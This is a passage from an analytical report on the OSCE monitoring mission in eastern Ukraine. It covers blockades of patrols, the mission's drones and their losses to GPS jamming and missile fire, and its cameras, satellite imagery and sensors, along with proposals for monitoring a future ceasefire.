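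On the afternoon of 17 October, monitors in Horlivka, north-east of Donetsk, saw someone chaining and padlocking the vehicle gates of the hotel where they were based while two members of the armed formations stood by, according to an OSCE spot report (2021). The hotel's owner cited orders from the "mayor". An hour later, two men told mission staff that they could walk around the hotel and its car park but could not leave until Ukraine released the prisoner. Patrols resumed the next day, and The Moscow Times' *European Monitors Resume Eastern Ukraine Mission After Protests* (2021) reported the reopening on 19 October.

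The crowd in Donetsk stayed longer. On 20 October the OSCE (2021) said the mission could not send patrols from its Donetsk hub because of the protest and "in line with its safety and security measures". Two days later, up to 250 people were still outside the hotel by day. During the night, as many as 20 men had taken turns circling it, with at least two always at the entrance driveways, according to the daily report quoted in Promote Ukraine's *Russian backed militants stop blocking OSCE mission in Donetsk*. The OSCE (2021) again recorded no patrol movement.

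The gate of the OSCE office in Horlivka stayed padlocked for about a day, but the crowd in Donetsk kept patrols indoors for at least eight days. One possible reason is that padlocking the gate plainly violated the office's immunity, while the crowd could pass for public anger. The mission's safety rules also kept patrols indoors, because no responsible manager would drive unarmed civilians through a hostile crowd. Patrols from other bases continued, so the mission could still observe much of the region.

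### What mixed nationality did for safety

Having a Russian member did not protect the patrol that Russian-backed gunmen detained in Sievierodonetsk. They held the Russian monitor for as long as his or her German, Dutch and Spanish colleagues. The patrol without a Russian was released two days earlier. The captors in Sloviansk had freed the last of the military inspectors, none of them Russian, after eight days.

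These cases are very few, and each may have involved different captors. Eurasia Daily Monitor argues that Moscow used the inspectors as bargaining chips. If so, their being Western may have both prolonged their captivity and given Russia a reason to end it. The European Court of Human Rights later found that Russia had control, but that does not mean every militia at a roadblock took orders from Moscow.

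A Russian's presence could protect a patrol only if the gunmen knew about it, cared and had time to act on it. In March 2017, the presence of a Russian officer at the filtration station did not prevent the shooting there. A buried mine can explode regardless of who is in the vehicle. In October 2021, the mission had 27 Russian monitors, according to the OSCE, but the crowd in Donetsk still kept the mission's patrols from going out.

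The Russians' presence may still have deterred some attacks, since there would be no record of attacks that were deterred, and an all-Western mission might have fared worse. The range of nationalities probably helped more in getting captured monitors released than in preventing attacks. In June 2014 eight governments, including Russia's, had citizens in captivity, so Moscow had a direct interest in getting the monitors out. But each of those governments could also decide afterwards that eastern Ukraine was too dangerous for its citizens.

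## Drones, jamming and shootdowns

Patrols did not work after dark, and from April 2017 they kept to hard surfaces, so the mission could observe much of the conflict zone only from the air. It began flying drones in October 2014, the first OSCE mission to do so. The Memorandum of September 2014 banned foreign drones from the security zone along the contact line but exempted the OSCE's. Soldiers on both sides still shot at the mission's drones. By 2020, interference with the GPS satellite signals that drones use to find their position affected most long-range flights.

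### Three sizes of drone

The smallest drones, the mini-UAVs, were quadcopters that could fly three to five kilometres. *Technological Innovation in the OSCE* (Giardullo, Dorn and Stodilka, 2020) identifies them as DJI Phantoms and Inspires, ordinary commercial models. Specially trained monitors flew them during patrols, so the monitors had to be within five kilometres of whatever they wanted to see. The mid-range drones were mostly fixed-wing aircraft from the French company Delair-Tech, with a range of 15 to 30 km. Some could land only on soft ground, which monitors often could not use because of the rule about hard surfaces. The mission introduced both types in November 2015 and later had more than 50 of them.

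The mission's long-range drone was the Camcopter S-100, an unmanned helicopter made by the Austrian company Schiebel. It had a range of 160 km and could fly for six hours, according to Oman Observer's *Long-range drones return to monitor Ukraine conflict*. The article quotes a former operator who had watched men smoking at night from five kilometres away. The Camcopter was the mission's only drone with an infrared camera. The contractor's staff flew it and operated the camera, usually with an OSCE monitor beside them to say where to point it, and the OSCE owned the pictures.

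Night flights mattered because about 60% of the ceasefire violations that the mission recorded between July and September 2019 took place after dark. Giardullo and colleagues also report how the mission found weapons in breach of the withdrawal lines in those months. A few long-range Camcopter drones accounted for 44% of the finds, patrols by several hundred monitors for 34%, mini-UAVs for 14% and mid-range drones for 0.4%. Satellite and other aerial imagery made up most of the rest.

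The long-range drones were also the only way to watch the Russian border for hours at a time. The mission made 32 long-range drone flights there in the second half of 2020, all but one at night, according to the OSCE report on restrictions in that period.

### Military offers and a commercial contract

The OSCE first considered drones in June 2014, when President Poroshenko proposed a buffer zone along the Russian border. After the September ceasefire, several governments offered military drones. The Moscow Times (2014) reported a French spokesman as saying that France and Germany had offered theirs at the OSCE's request. On 17 October, Germany, France, Italy and Russia jointly offered drones in Milan.

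The OSCE's uncertain legal status was one obstacle. Another was that the offers included armed soldiers in uniform to protect the drones, which would have undermined the mission's civilian character. According to the OSCE study of the first five years, accepting the offers would have required a new mandate from the Permanent Council and an agreement on the status of foreign forces, ratified by Ukraine's parliament. Russia's participation in the joint offer would have been a further problem, since its army would have helped to monitor a war in which it was fighting.

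By then the OSCE had a commercial supplier. FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, reports that Schiebel had been on an indefinite, month-by-month contract since 13 August. The first package consisted of four aircraft, two ground control stations, six operators and three maintenance staff. On 23 October 2014, six days after the offer in Milan, the mission flew a Camcopter in front of journalists near Mariupol. The OSCE announced that flights would at first cover the area from south of Donetsk to the Sea of Azov, as far east as the Russian border.

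The mission got drones into the air within weeks of the ceasefire by hiring a company, but the company could leave if the work became too dangerous or expensive.

### The first losses and a gap of almost 20 months

Interference with GPS signals was already disrupting flights in November 2014, according to GPS World. On 2 December a drone's camera showed a military-style truck with six people around it near Pavlopil, north-east of Mariupol. Almost immediately someone fired eight to ten rounds at the drone, probably from a 23 mm anti-aircraft gun, and missed, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OSCE mission claims another fire incident occurred with their drone* (2014). On 2 February 2015 a Camcopter came back with a hole in a rotor blade. The next day the mission lost contact with another one north of Mariupol, leaving it with two working aircraft out of four.

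Losses became more frequent in 2016. A Camcopter flying over Ozerianivka, on the edge of Horlivka, filmed a Strela-10 missile launcher shortly before its crew lost all contact with the aircraft. Monitors in Horlivka heard an explosion from that direction at about the same time. The OSCE reported that they could not reach the presumed crash site because both armies told them it was mined. A week later the mission lost another Camcopter over Korsun, where it had filmed an anti-aircraft gun and a missile launcher the day before. UNIAN, relaying an article in Foreign Policy, adds a third loss on 25 July, when an aircraft crashed after its communications failed.

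The mission flew no long-range drones for almost 20 months after 3 August 2016, so it could not use them to watch at night. Peško, writing as an OSCE official, attributes the gap to "extended contract negotiations" and says that worsening security led suppliers to withdraw or raise their prices. Giardullo and colleagues quote an account in which the supplier ended the contract because the risk was excessive. The two explanations are compatible, since the shootdowns would have made any new contract difficult to negotiate. RFE/RL (2018) reports that senior American and Ukrainian officials accused the separatists of shooting down drones to conceal what they were doing. The OSCE assigned no responsibility, citing its lack of access to the crash sites.

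Camcopters returned on 28 March 2018 under a new service contract. At the launch, Alexander Hug said he expected the sides not to interfere with them "by jamming, shooting or otherwise", according to the OSCE (2018).

Eleven weeks later, on 15 June, a Camcopter over Betmanove, north-east of Donetsk, recorded the trail of a missile below it. The camera then showed an Osa, a mobile anti-aircraft missile system, firing a second missile towards the drone from about four kilometres away. About three minutes later, a gun beside the launcher opened fire. All the fire missed, and the drone returned safely. The OSCE placed the launcher near Panteleimonivka, in territory held by the armed formations. This was much better evidence than the mission usually had, because the drone survived and its camera had filmed the launcher firing.

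### How jamming worked

GPS signals are very weak when they arrive because the satellites are so far away, so a transmitter on the same frequency can drown them out over a wide area. A jammed drone's engine and camera may keep working, but it can no longer fix its position by satellite, and its crew may lose control of where it goes. Interference with the radio link between the drone and its crew is a separate danger.

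The Camcopter had two GPS receivers. When one lost its signal, the mission recorded "probable jamming". When both did, it called this dual interference and recorded "jamming". The distinction was sensible because two receivers are unlikely to malfunction at the same moment.

A flight on 23 April 2021 shows how a crew could respond to jamming (OSCE, 2021). The Camcopter took off at 19:00 from its base at Stepanivka, in government-controlled territory north of Donetsk, and met interference at once. Five minutes later both receivers were affected. The crew needed a gap in the jamming to switch from the short-range antenna to the long-range one, could not find one, and ordered the aircraft home at 19:09. It circled for 40 minutes while they waited for a GPS signal. At 19:30 the mission asked both sides to stop jamming, but the interference continued. At 19:51, fearing they would lose control,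 the crew switched to an emergency control mode. A minute later the aircraft landed hard, damaging its fuel tank, landing gear and camera. The mission suspended long-range flights while technicians assessed the aircraft.

The mission could not tell from any of this who was responsible. A jammed receiver shows that there is interference but not where it comes from, and the mission estimated that the transmitter could have been tens of kilometres away. Stepanivka was about 25 km from the contact line, so a jammer on either side might have reached it. The mission had seen jamming equipment on both sides.

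A drone's location could still suggest which side was more likely to have jammed it. A Ukrainian jammer would have needed an unusually long range to reach a drone far behind the contact line and close to Russia. Giardullo and colleagues write that advanced Russian jamming systems were appearing increasingly often in the conflict zone, which makes Russia a plausible source of much of the interference, but this does not establish who jammed a particular flight.

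### The night of 26 to 27 October 2018

From 7 August 2018, the mission's drones repeatedly filmed convoys at night on a dirt road near the Russian border, where there was no official crossing. *OSCE drone downed after it spotted Russian military movement by night* (Coynash, 2018) lists the sightings. On 10 October a drone filmed a truck with an anti-aircraft gun about two kilometres from the border, and the crew had to recall the drone that night after it lost its GPS signal several times.

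On 26 October a Camcopter drone left Stepanivka at about 22:03. At 01:18 its camera showed an Osa missile system and a fuel truck east of Nyzhnokrynske, 66 km east of Donetsk, and the crew turned the drone north. At 01:36 they saw seven trucks on a dirt road, driving south-west, away from the border. They turned back south to follow the convoy, which took the drone towards the missile system again. At 01:53 they lost all contact with the drone, which was at an altitude of about 2,100 metres. The OSCE (2018) reported intermittent jamming for about 35 minutes beforehand, so it began at about the time the crew saw the missile system.

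A second OSCE report (2018) describes the drone's final 30 seconds of data. It had been flying steadily in clear weather. It then lost its GPS signal, jumped about nine metres, swung off its heading and began to tumble, falling at nearly 1,500 metres a minute. A preliminary technical assessment concluded that something had most likely struck the drone, knocking out its anti-jamming system and the power supply to its payload.

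Over the next two days the mission flew ten mini-UAVs over the presumed crash sites and found no debris, but did film wheel tracks of uncertain age in a field. Eight people in Nyzhnokrynske separately told monitors they had heard an explosion to the south between 01:45 and 02:00.

The mission had therefore established that a missile system and a convoy were there, that the drone met interference, and that it went out of control close to where the missile system had been. The impact was a strong inference, because jamming alone does not easily explain a sudden jump and multiple system failures in an aircraft that had been flying steadily. The mission had no film of a launch and no wreckage, had not identified the Osa's crew, and did not say who was responsible.

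DW's *An OSCE drone monitoring activity in Ukraine was shot down* (2018) quotes a joint statement by Germany and France that the mission's evidence "suggests Russia and the separatists it backs bear responsibility". This is the most probable explanation, since the area was deep inside territory that those forces held and no Ukrainian missile system is known to have been nearby. It does not establish whether the decision to fire came from a Russian officer, a separatist commander or a nervous crew.

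Maria Zakharova, the Russian foreign ministry's spokeswoman, replied that the mission should have agreed the drone's route in advance with the two "people's republics", according to *Russia demands prior warning after OSCE drone catches it transporting weapons* (Coynash, 2018). The mission had followed its usual procedure for announcing flights. Coynash objects that agreeing the route would have let Russia hide the convoy. Patrols had the same problem when guards demanded to see their plans. Advance notice also makes a drone somewhat safer, however, because soldiers are less likely to mistake it for an enemy's.

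### The jamming at Stepanivka in 2021

Interference was already routine before 2021. In the second half of 2020, it affected about 70% of long-range drone flights. It was less common for mini and mid-range drones, with about 14 cases per 100 flights.

GPS interference began to reach the base on 21 March 2021. On the evening of 6 April, a Camcopter could not take off because neither of its GPS receivers was working properly. OSCE's *Spot Report 6/2021* (2021) calls this the first take-off that jamming had prevented since long-range flights began. Tests the next evening found interference at ground level. Over the previous two months, interference had affected 62.5% of long-range flights, no more than in late 2020, so the main change was where it occurred.

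On 8 April a Camcopter met dual interference 16 minutes after take-off but continued its planned flight for more than five hours. When it returned, the crew could not regain a GPS signal and had to land it in a field about 100 metres from its landing spot, according to the OSCE (2021). Crews could often work around jamming over the front, but at the base they had to land the aircraft precisely, and even a small error could wreck it.

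The next incident was the landing on 23 April that damaged an aircraft. The OSCE (2021) reported that on 6 May a crew needed three attempts to land the aircraft, which came down 600 metres from the landing spot without visible damage. It also reported that on 17 May another emergency landing damaged an aircraft's tail and rear fuselage, and long-range flights stopped again.

On 29 June the crew lost control of a Camcopter during its second attempt to land, and it crashed and burned in a field four kilometres from the base. The next morning monitors recovered the camera pod and a GPS tracker. They also sent two mini-UAVs to film the wreck, but interference kept both from reaching it, the OSCE (2021) reported.

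Ukraine's ambassador to the OSCE, Yevhenii Tsymbaliuk, responded that it was "high time" for Russia to stop supplying jamming systems to the Donbas, according to Ukrinform's *Tsymbaliuk urges Russia to stop supplying jammers to occupied areas*. The timing gives his accusation some support. Breaking Defense (2021) reported that the interference at the base began while Russia was massing troops near Ukraine, and that tens of thousands of them remained near the border in May. Russia had an interest in limiting what the mission could see.

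But Ukrainian forces also had a reason to jam, because they were expecting a possible attack and a jammer meant to stop enemy drones would also have affected the OSCE's. The interference at ground level could also have come from the Ukrainian side, since hills and the horizon block many distant transmitters, though one on a tall mast or an aircraft could have reached Stepanivka from across the line. The public evidence does not establish which side was responsible.

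The interference continued into the autumn of 2021, when the mission counted 121 cases across its fleet in two weeks, 42 of them involving long-range drones (OSCE, 2021). Ukrinform had reported 33 cases for two weeks at the start of that year.

### Gunfire from both sides

Ukrainian soldiers turned back few patrols at checkpoints, but they seem to have shot at drones about as often as the armed formations did. In 2016 Hug presented evidence that troops on both sides had fired at drones near Stanytsia Luhanska, according to the Ukraine Crisis Media Center. Early in 2018 he said that the mission's drones had come under small-arms fire ten times that year, six times from government-controlled areas and four from the other side, Interfax-Ukraine (2018) reported. In the second half of 2020 the mission recorded 17 such cases, nine of them in government-controlled areas.

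These counts are small and do not show how many flights each side made. Some soldiers may not have known whose drone was overhead, since a Phantom looks the same whoever is flying it. The mission announced its flights in advance, but word did not necessarily reach the soldiers in the trench. Any shooting at a mini-UAV endangered the monitors, who were never far from the aircraft.

On 2 February 2022, near Chasiv Yar, a government-held town north of Donetsk, a Ukrainian soldier told an OSCE patrol that it could not fly its mini-UAV there and that he had heard nothing about a planned flight. A second soldier then told the monitors to land it and warned that his side would shoot down any others they launched from that spot. Ignorance explains only part of the soldiers' response, since both knew by then that the drone belonged to the OSCE. The monitors landed it and left. The drone had also probably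 been jammed during the flight, according to the OSCE (2022).

The known cases involving heavier weapons are less evenly divided. The missiles filmed in June 2018 came from territory held by the armed formations, and the Camcopters that went down soon after filming missile systems in 2016 and 2018 were also over such territory.

### Losses and their cost

Between October 2014 and the end of March 2019, the mission lost 29 drones of all sizes that it could not recover. Nine long-range aircraft were lost or shot down in its first five years, according to the OSCE study. The table lists long-range losses that the mission's reports or the press described individually. It includes only six of those nine, so its yearly figures are minimums.

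| Year | Long-range drones lost | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1 | Contact lost north of Mariupol |
| 2016 | 3 | Two in areas where the drone had recently filmed missile launchers; one after a sudden loss of communication |
| 2017 | 0 | No long-range flights |
| 2018 | 1 | Most likely an impact, near Nyzhnokrynske |
| 2019 | 2 | Both during dual GPS interference |
| 2021 | 1 | Crash while landing at Stepanivka under dual interference |

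The OSCE reported that the first loss of 2019 came on 18 February, when a drone began to spin near Berdianka after 11 minutes of dual jamming. Another went down near Horlivka on 19 April after more than an hour of interference, though the OSCE considered it too early to name a cause. In 2020 the mission lost ten mini-UAVs in the first half of the year and failed to recover four in the second.

Long-range drones took up almost 17% of the mission's budget in 2016, or more than 16 million euros. Drone service contracts awarded in 2018 came to 26.3 million euros over two years. These sums covered a whole service, including pilots and maintenance, so they do not show the price of a lost aircraft. The contractor bore that loss under a risk-sharing arrangement, and some OSCE states helped to pay with voluntary contributions. This protected the mission from a sudden bill, though a supplier that kept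 losing aircraft could be expected to charge more or withdraw.

### Whether interference was evidence

An attempt to blind a sensor can reveal something about the person who makes it. The Center for Public Integrity (2022) observes that lights or lasers aimed at the mission's fixed cameras are "a kind of information" about what is going on nearby. Similarly, the mission might have learned where to look when a drone was jammed.

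Jamming was too common for that to work well. If seven flights in ten meet interference, one more jammed flight is weak evidence of what is on the ground. Changes in the pattern were more informative, such as jamming that began just as a missile system came into view, or interference that moved from the front to the airfield.

The loss of a drone after it filmed a missile system is weaker evidence of concealment than it looks. A drone flying above rifle range is most likely to be shot down near an anti-aircraft weapon, and its camera will often have filmed that weapon first. The sequence shows that someone nearby could shoot the drone down, but not that they did so to hide something. Before 27 October 2018 the mission had filmed convoys on the same dirt road several times without losing a drone, so a convoy alone was evidently not always enough to provoke an attack.

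Interference with the mission's drones was better evidence of obstruction. The sides had agreed to respond quickly to interference with the mission's equipment, and every jammed flight was a sign that someone was breaking the spirit of that agreement. Yet the mission left jamming out of its totals of restrictions, which hid much of the problem. In the second half of 2020, the totals omitted 299 cases of jamming or probable jamming, more than all the restrictions the mission did count.

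Jamming cost little because it used equipment the armies already had, and it was fairly safe for whoever was responsible because the mission could not say which army had switched it on. It rarely blocked the mission's view completely, and long-range drones still found many weapons in 2019. But disrupting one flight could prevent others. After an emergency landing, the mission grounded its long-range drones for inspection and could not observe from the air on the nights that followed.

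## Cameras, satellite images, sound sensors and the handling of data

When jamming grounded the long-range drones, the mission still had its fixed cameras, which worked through the night. It also received satellite images, mainly with European Union support, and tested acoustic sensors near the front. Staff in Kyiv had to review all this data, and the mission was always short of people who could do so.

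### Cameras at the hotspots

The mission had cameras at Shyrokyne, a village east of Mariupol, from January 2016 and added more near Donetsk airport a few months later, according to Giardullo and colleagues. It had 20 camera systems by May 2019 and 27 by April 2021, when Andreas Wittkowsky described them in Global Observatory's *Human or Machine?* The cameras stood at hotspots, at the crossing points that civilians used, and in the three disengagement areas.

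The mission used both daylight and thermal cameras. Thermal cameras register heat and can pick up a muzzle flash or a warm engine in the dark. Germany donated some of them. Most of the cameras sat on mounts about six metres high, which gave a decent view over flat fields but not over a ridge or a row of trees. The mission put a few on trailers so it could move them.

Electricity was a constant problem. The grid near the front was unreliable, so most cameras needed a generator, and technicians could visit only occasionally. An opponent could also disable cameras without going near them by cutting power to a relay station, as armed men in Donetsk did in 2016.

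Others attacked the cameras directly. In October 2017 the mission published a video of someone shining a bright beam into its camera at Stanytsia Luhanska, and blamed the Luhansk "people's republic" by name, which it would not have done for a ceasefire violation. *Widening the ceasefire toolkit*, a European Leadership Network paper by Dando, Egeland and Schutte (2025), reports that snipers and saboteurs disabled cameras several times. The paper draws on the fullest account of the mission's equipment, *Ceasefire Monitoring and Verification and the Use of Technology* (2024) by Hug, the mission's former deputy chief monitor.

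The mission had to obtain security guarantees from both sides before it installed a camera. Soldiers therefore knew where the cameras were and could work out roughly what they covered.

### What the camera recordings prove

Wittkowsky judged in Global Observatory that by 2021 technical systems of all kinds recorded most of the ceasefire violations in the mission's statistics, mainly because so much of the shooting happened at night, when patrols stayed in. Cameras alone accounted for a smaller share. The tables in the daily report of 10 December 2019, for example, listed dozens of violations that cameras had recorded and more than a hundred that monitors had heard.

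The cameras' share of recorded violations also depended on how much the mission patrolled, and the pandemic reduced patrols by about a quarter in late 2020. Suppose patrols record 600 violations in a month and cameras record 200, a quarter of the total. If reduced patrolling then lowers the patrols' count by a quarter, to 450, the cameras' share rises to 31%, although neither the fighting nor the cameras have changed.

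Camera placement affected the figures too. Four hotspots accounted for about 76% of all violations recorded in 2020, according to Ukrinform's *OSCE names four hotspots in Donbas*. They included the areas around Donetsk airport and east of Mariupol, where the mission had placed cameras years before because the fighting was heavy. But a camera that runs all night also adds to the count, so a village with a camera would look more violent than an equally shelled village without one.

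A recorded flash was good evidence that something had fired or exploded at a particular time, but it did not show who was responsible or whether anyone had broken the ceasefire. According to a footnote to the OSCE's table of violations for 13 December 2021, the entries may include live-fire exercises and controlled detonations (OSCE, 2021).

### Satellite images

The mission began using satellite images in June 2015. The EU's diplomatic service later provided support worth almost six million euros, and three agencies supplied the images and the analysis. Giardullo and colleagues name two of them, the American company DigitalGlobe and the EU Satellite Centre. The mission thus relied on suppliers from countries that backed Ukraine for its satellite images.

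In 2017 the EU centre delivered 510 products, or about ten a week. Some identified military equipment or compared two dates to show what had changed. Others covered the contact line, training areas, railway stations and battle damage. The satellite images were most useful for places that patrols could not enter, for example because they were turned back at a checkpoint.

But a satellite captures an area only briefly as it passes over. Cloud blocks ordinary cameras, and the radar satellites that can image through it are slower to use and more expensive. Orbits are also predictable, so a crew that knew the schedule could leave a howitzer in a barn until the satellite had passed. Dando and colleagues, again citing Hug, write that the parties were suspected of timing certain activities for when they knew the mission's satellites were not overhead.

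Satellite and other aerial images accounted for 7% of the weapons that the mission found in breach of the withdrawal lines between July and September 2019. This probably understates their value, since the mission also used them to plan its operations. If a drone crew used an image to decide where to look, any weapons it found could be counted as drone finds.

Monitors in the field often struggled to get satellite images quickly. Giardullo and colleagues attribute this to a lack of technical knowledge and to a rule that all requests go through the Operations Unit at headquarters.

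### Sound sensors

An acoustic sensor near the front can register gunfire that no patrol is close enough to hear. Hug said in 2017 that such sensors could detect violations, show the direction of fire and, in some circumstances, pinpoint its source. That would have helped the mission establish where fire came from, which was the question it found hardest to answer.

The mission's two acoustic sensors produced poor results, and it reported difficulties installing them. Because they worked in the range of human hearing, they had to be placed close to the contact line, where they were as exposed as the cameras. Giardullo and colleagues saw no clear success and complained that the mission had published too little for anyone to assess the equipment properly. Dando and colleagues write that the mission gave up the sensors in 2020, but Wittkowsky described them in April 2021 as still on trial. Either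 way, the mission still monitored sound mainly through people who stood outside and wrote down what they heard.

At the end of 2019 the mission was also buying fixed and portable detectors for gases including carbon monoxide and chlorine. The possible need for them had been clear since 2017, when a shell hit the chlorine store at the Donetsk water filtration station.

### From a flash to a line in the report

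On a normal day the mission received 50 to 60 patrol reports, pictures from dozens of drone flights, satellite images and continuous video from the fixed cameras. It set up an information management cell in 2015–16 to cope with the volume. In 2018 it added a Technical Monitoring Centre in Kyiv, where staff watched the live feeds around the clock. That year it also turned some monitors' jobs into technical ones.

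When a thermal camera near Donetsk airport recorded a flash at night, an encrypted satellite link carried the video to the Technical Monitoring Centre, where an operator cut out a short clip. Operators cut hundreds of clips on some days. Colleagues compared the clip with anything a patrol had heard from its base that night. If a shell had hit a house, a patrol might examine the crater the next day to estimate where the fire came from. These estimates were among the mission's most disputed findings, and patrols often had to make them quickly because the area was still dangerous. *Analysis for Peace* (Dorn and Giardullo, 2020) reports that the staff who compiled the reports therefore encouraged patrols to attach photographs and drone pictures.

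The mission then recorded the flash as a line in its daily report, with a time, place and description. The clip normally stayed inside the mission, because only the Chief Monitor could decide to publish it, on the advice of his deputies and senior staff. The mission rarely released video from fixed cameras, though it did publish thermal footage from Shyrokyne in August 2016. This caution had a drawback because, as Dorn and Giardullo point out, a party finds it harder to deny a violation outright when the public can see the pictures.

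Comparing sources worked best by day. The mission depended most on its cameras at night, when it often had no patrol close enough to confirm what they had recorded.

Old material was hard to search. Field offices had little storage, so drone crews kept the last few months of footage and headquarters kept the rest. A monitor who wanted everything the mission had filmed at one farm had to request the flight logs and images. The mission was introducing a mapping system to bring its information together, but in 2021 Wittkowsky's Global Observatory article still listed full integration of the data and access to older information as work to be done.

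The mission also had too few specialists. Governments could rarely lend image analysts, and Wittkowsky writes that technical qualifications in general remained in high demand. The mission responded by training its own monitors. Courses in remote sensing and in research with public sources began in 2019, and staff asked some participating States for training in AI and machine learning. One international adviser and one or two Ukrainian officers did most of the work of finding trends in this information, in a mission of more than 1,300 people.

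Wittkowsky thinks the mission should have begun by writing down what it needed the equipment for. Instead it learned by trial and error, sometimes at considerable cost.

### Who could see the raw material

The OSCE had no system of security clearances like those of NATO or the EU. The mission's highest label was "OSCE Restricted", which it put on documents such as the daily plan of operations. It shared its most sensitive information by giving individual members access to particular electronic folders. Still, most monitors could see recent drone footage fairly easily, according to Dorn and Giardullo, one of whom had served in the mission. Monitors signed a pledge not to share images with outsiders.

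These rules restricted people by task and, as Dorn and Giardullo describe them, did not distinguish between a Russian monitor and a Finnish one. Only the pledge kept a disloyal monitor from misusing pictures of the other side's trenches. Sending more of the live feeds to Kyiv probably reduced the risk, since few of the 125 international staff at headquarters were Russian, but it also made the field teams more dependent on Kyiv.

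Giardullo and colleagues mention a concern that the parties were secretly watching the video from the mission's drones, which may not have required help from a disloyal monitor. The only evidence they cite is what a Ukrainian officer told Dorn in 2017.

The United Nations tried a stricter approach in Mali. The Netherlands provided an intelligence unit there whose database was secured to NATO standards, and only people with NATO clearances could open it. Much of the information never reached the rest of the mission. The OSCE could hardly have copied this, because Russia would not have accepted a mission whose Western members kept files the others could not open. Colleagues from rival states can check one another's work only if they see the same evidence, but some of them may then pass it on.

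The mission was stricter about sharing images externally. Raw images were for internal use. Annotated versions could go to partner organisations or the public with the approval of the Chief Monitor, a deputy or, exceptionally, the head of a unit. Approval was easier to get for partners than for publication. Diplomats saw drone pictures and videos at briefings, and negotiators in Minsk used the mission's images when working out how to repair the bridge at Stanytsia Luhanska.

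### Whether machines can replace monitors

Monitoring equipment can work day and night, and losing it is less serious than losing a monitor. It can also help against accusations of bias, since a party can more easily accuse a monitor of lying than dismiss a recording. Kemp (2026), in *Enabling Peace*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, reports that Hug nevertheless concluded that technology should be used as part of a wider monitoring operation, not on its own. Kemp adds that the parties may come to ignore violations that people saw but no device recorded.

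Wittkowsky argues for human monitors because patrols did more than count. Monitors with a civilian background tended to seek out residents, listen to complaints and ask what had caused an incident, while former soldiers often did only the minimum the task required. Patrols that combined the two gathered more information and made the mission more welcome. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, likewise considers dialogue and de-escalation the work machines are least able to take over.

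In 2022 the force that observes the peace between Egypt and Israel replaced its staff on the island of Tiran with remote-controlled cameras. Kemp wonders whether this would work on the Black Sea or the Dnipro river, though Egypt and Israel had been at peace for more than forty years and had little reason to shoot at the cameras.

In *How to monitor a new ceasefire in Ukraine*, Verjee and Sticher doubt that better equipment changes behaviour, because the mission kept adding equipment and the parties did not necessarily comply any better. With more equipment, monitors are also tempted to log every shot, which shows little about how much each one matters. Verjee and Sticher would focus the sensors on serious violations. Kemp cites further work by Verjee suggesting that armies expect fewer consequences for attacking a device than for obstructing a person, and may attack devices to test how the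 monitors react, so sensors can provoke violence as well as deter it.

Dando and colleagues accept that no sensor can make up for a lack of political will, but they argue that political will may not be enough either. A local commander may start shooting without orders, or one side may mistake an accident for an attack, and leaders who want to keep the peace then need information they can trust, fast. This view is compatible with Verjee and Sticher's because they are considering different situations. Verjee and Sticher generalise from Minsk, where violations continued for years with the leaders' knowledge, while Dando and colleagues have in mind a ceasefire that both governments want to keep but fear the other will break. Sensors are much more useful in the second case, but the mission's record cannot be used to test this because it comes entirely from the first.

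### Designs for a future ceasefire in Ukraine

Three recent proposals would give machines a much larger role: the RAND study by Charap and colleagues, the paper by Dando and colleagues, and Kemp's proposal. All three were written for a ceasefire that did not yet exist.

In a RAND study, Charap and colleagues measure a line of about 3,300 km, including coast and borders. Past peacekeeping missions imply that it would need roughly 330,000 peacekeepers, or 100 per kilometre, which they call impossible. The Geneva centre had earlier suggested between 15,000 and 50,000 monitors or more, and Kemp assumes a front of just over 1,000 km. The estimates differ so widely partly because they are based on different tasks. In the spring of 2021 the OSCE had slightly more than one monitor per kilometre of contact line, and at that density 3,300 km would need only about 4,000. Many thought that mission was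 too thin, but the figure suggests there are options besides 330,000 peacekeepers or a network of machines.

The RAND study matches equipment to terrain. Tethered balloons with cameras would watch the forests on the northern border, where ground sensors are of little use. Long-range drones and radars that trace shells back to the gun would cover the open steppe in the east. Monitoring in towns, where people have learned to fear drones, would rely more on fixed cameras and acoustic sensors. Buoys and uncrewed boats would patrol the Dnipro and the Black Sea.

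Dando and colleagues propose detecting explosions by their seismic waves and low-frequency sound, called infrasound. The seismic waves travel through the ground at up to about 8 km a second, and the sound travels through the air at about 0.34 km a second. At those speeds, a station 50 km away registers the tremor after about six seconds and the infrasound after about 147. The time between the two gives the distance to the explosion, and a group of sensors gives its direction. Seismometers can sit in a basement or bunker far behind the front, out of snipers' reach.

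The Norwegian institute NORSAR, where two of the three authors work, tested the method during the invasion, using an array of seismometers north-west of Kyiv that belongs to the network for detecting nuclear tests. Between 24 February and 3 November 2022, its system automatically located 1,282 explosions in an area of about 300 by 220 km. The results agreed well with a public map of reported attacks and included many explosions that the media had missed. Infrasound showed up in only about 30% of cases.

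A good seismometer costs about 20,000 dollars and an infrasound instrument about 10,000, so a hundred of each would cost about three million dollars before installation and staff. The OSCE's 2018 drone contracts cost almost nine times that figure, in euros.

The method cannot detect rifle or machine-gun fire, so it would have missed most of what the monitors in Svitlodarsk heard on that October night in 2016. The existing stations also miss light mortars and grenades, and their coverage is worst in the south and east, where most of the front lies. Locating an explosion also does not show who caused it.

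Dando and colleagues expect both sides to keep the stations running, because the stations on a country's own territory are the most likely to detect attacks against it. Under a nuclear test ban, a state has the opposite incentive, since its own stations might expose its tests. The argument is persuasive for shelling that the victim wants the world to know about, but weaker for a hit on an ammunition dump, because an army may not want the enemy's gunners to know exactly where their shells landed.

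Sensors could also help monitor withdrawn weapons. Kemp suggests alarms around storage sites to detect anything going in or out. Dando and colleagues propose buried fibre-optic cable, which can detect vehicles and even footsteps, though they caution that the technique is still new. With either system, the OSCE would have known when weapons left a depot between visits, but neither would make up for a missing declaration.

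Charap and colleagues, like Kemp, want a single centre to combine the data, using AI to reduce the number of analysts. Kemp would perhaps put it in a third country and let both parties enter and read information. Digital watermarks and a record of who had handled each file would prevent either party from tampering with the evidence unnoticed. Equal access would make it harder for either side to claim that the monitors were hiding something. But it would also give each army pictures of the other's positions, and Kemp acknowledges that parties may see little difference between monitoring and spying. Delayed or blurred images might be an acceptable compromise, though warnings would be slower.

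The two proposals would also make interference with sensors a separate violation. The OSCE's experience with jamming suggests that such a rule needs a way of locating the transmitter, or monitors will again report violations without being able to identify who is responsible. Kemp adds that, in negotiations, a side that objects to either advanced equipment or monitors should have to accept more of the other. In the Donbas, the mission's monitors and equipment were both obstructed, and no party had to accept more of one in exchange for limiting the other.

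## Counting violations, naming the responsible side, and charges of bias

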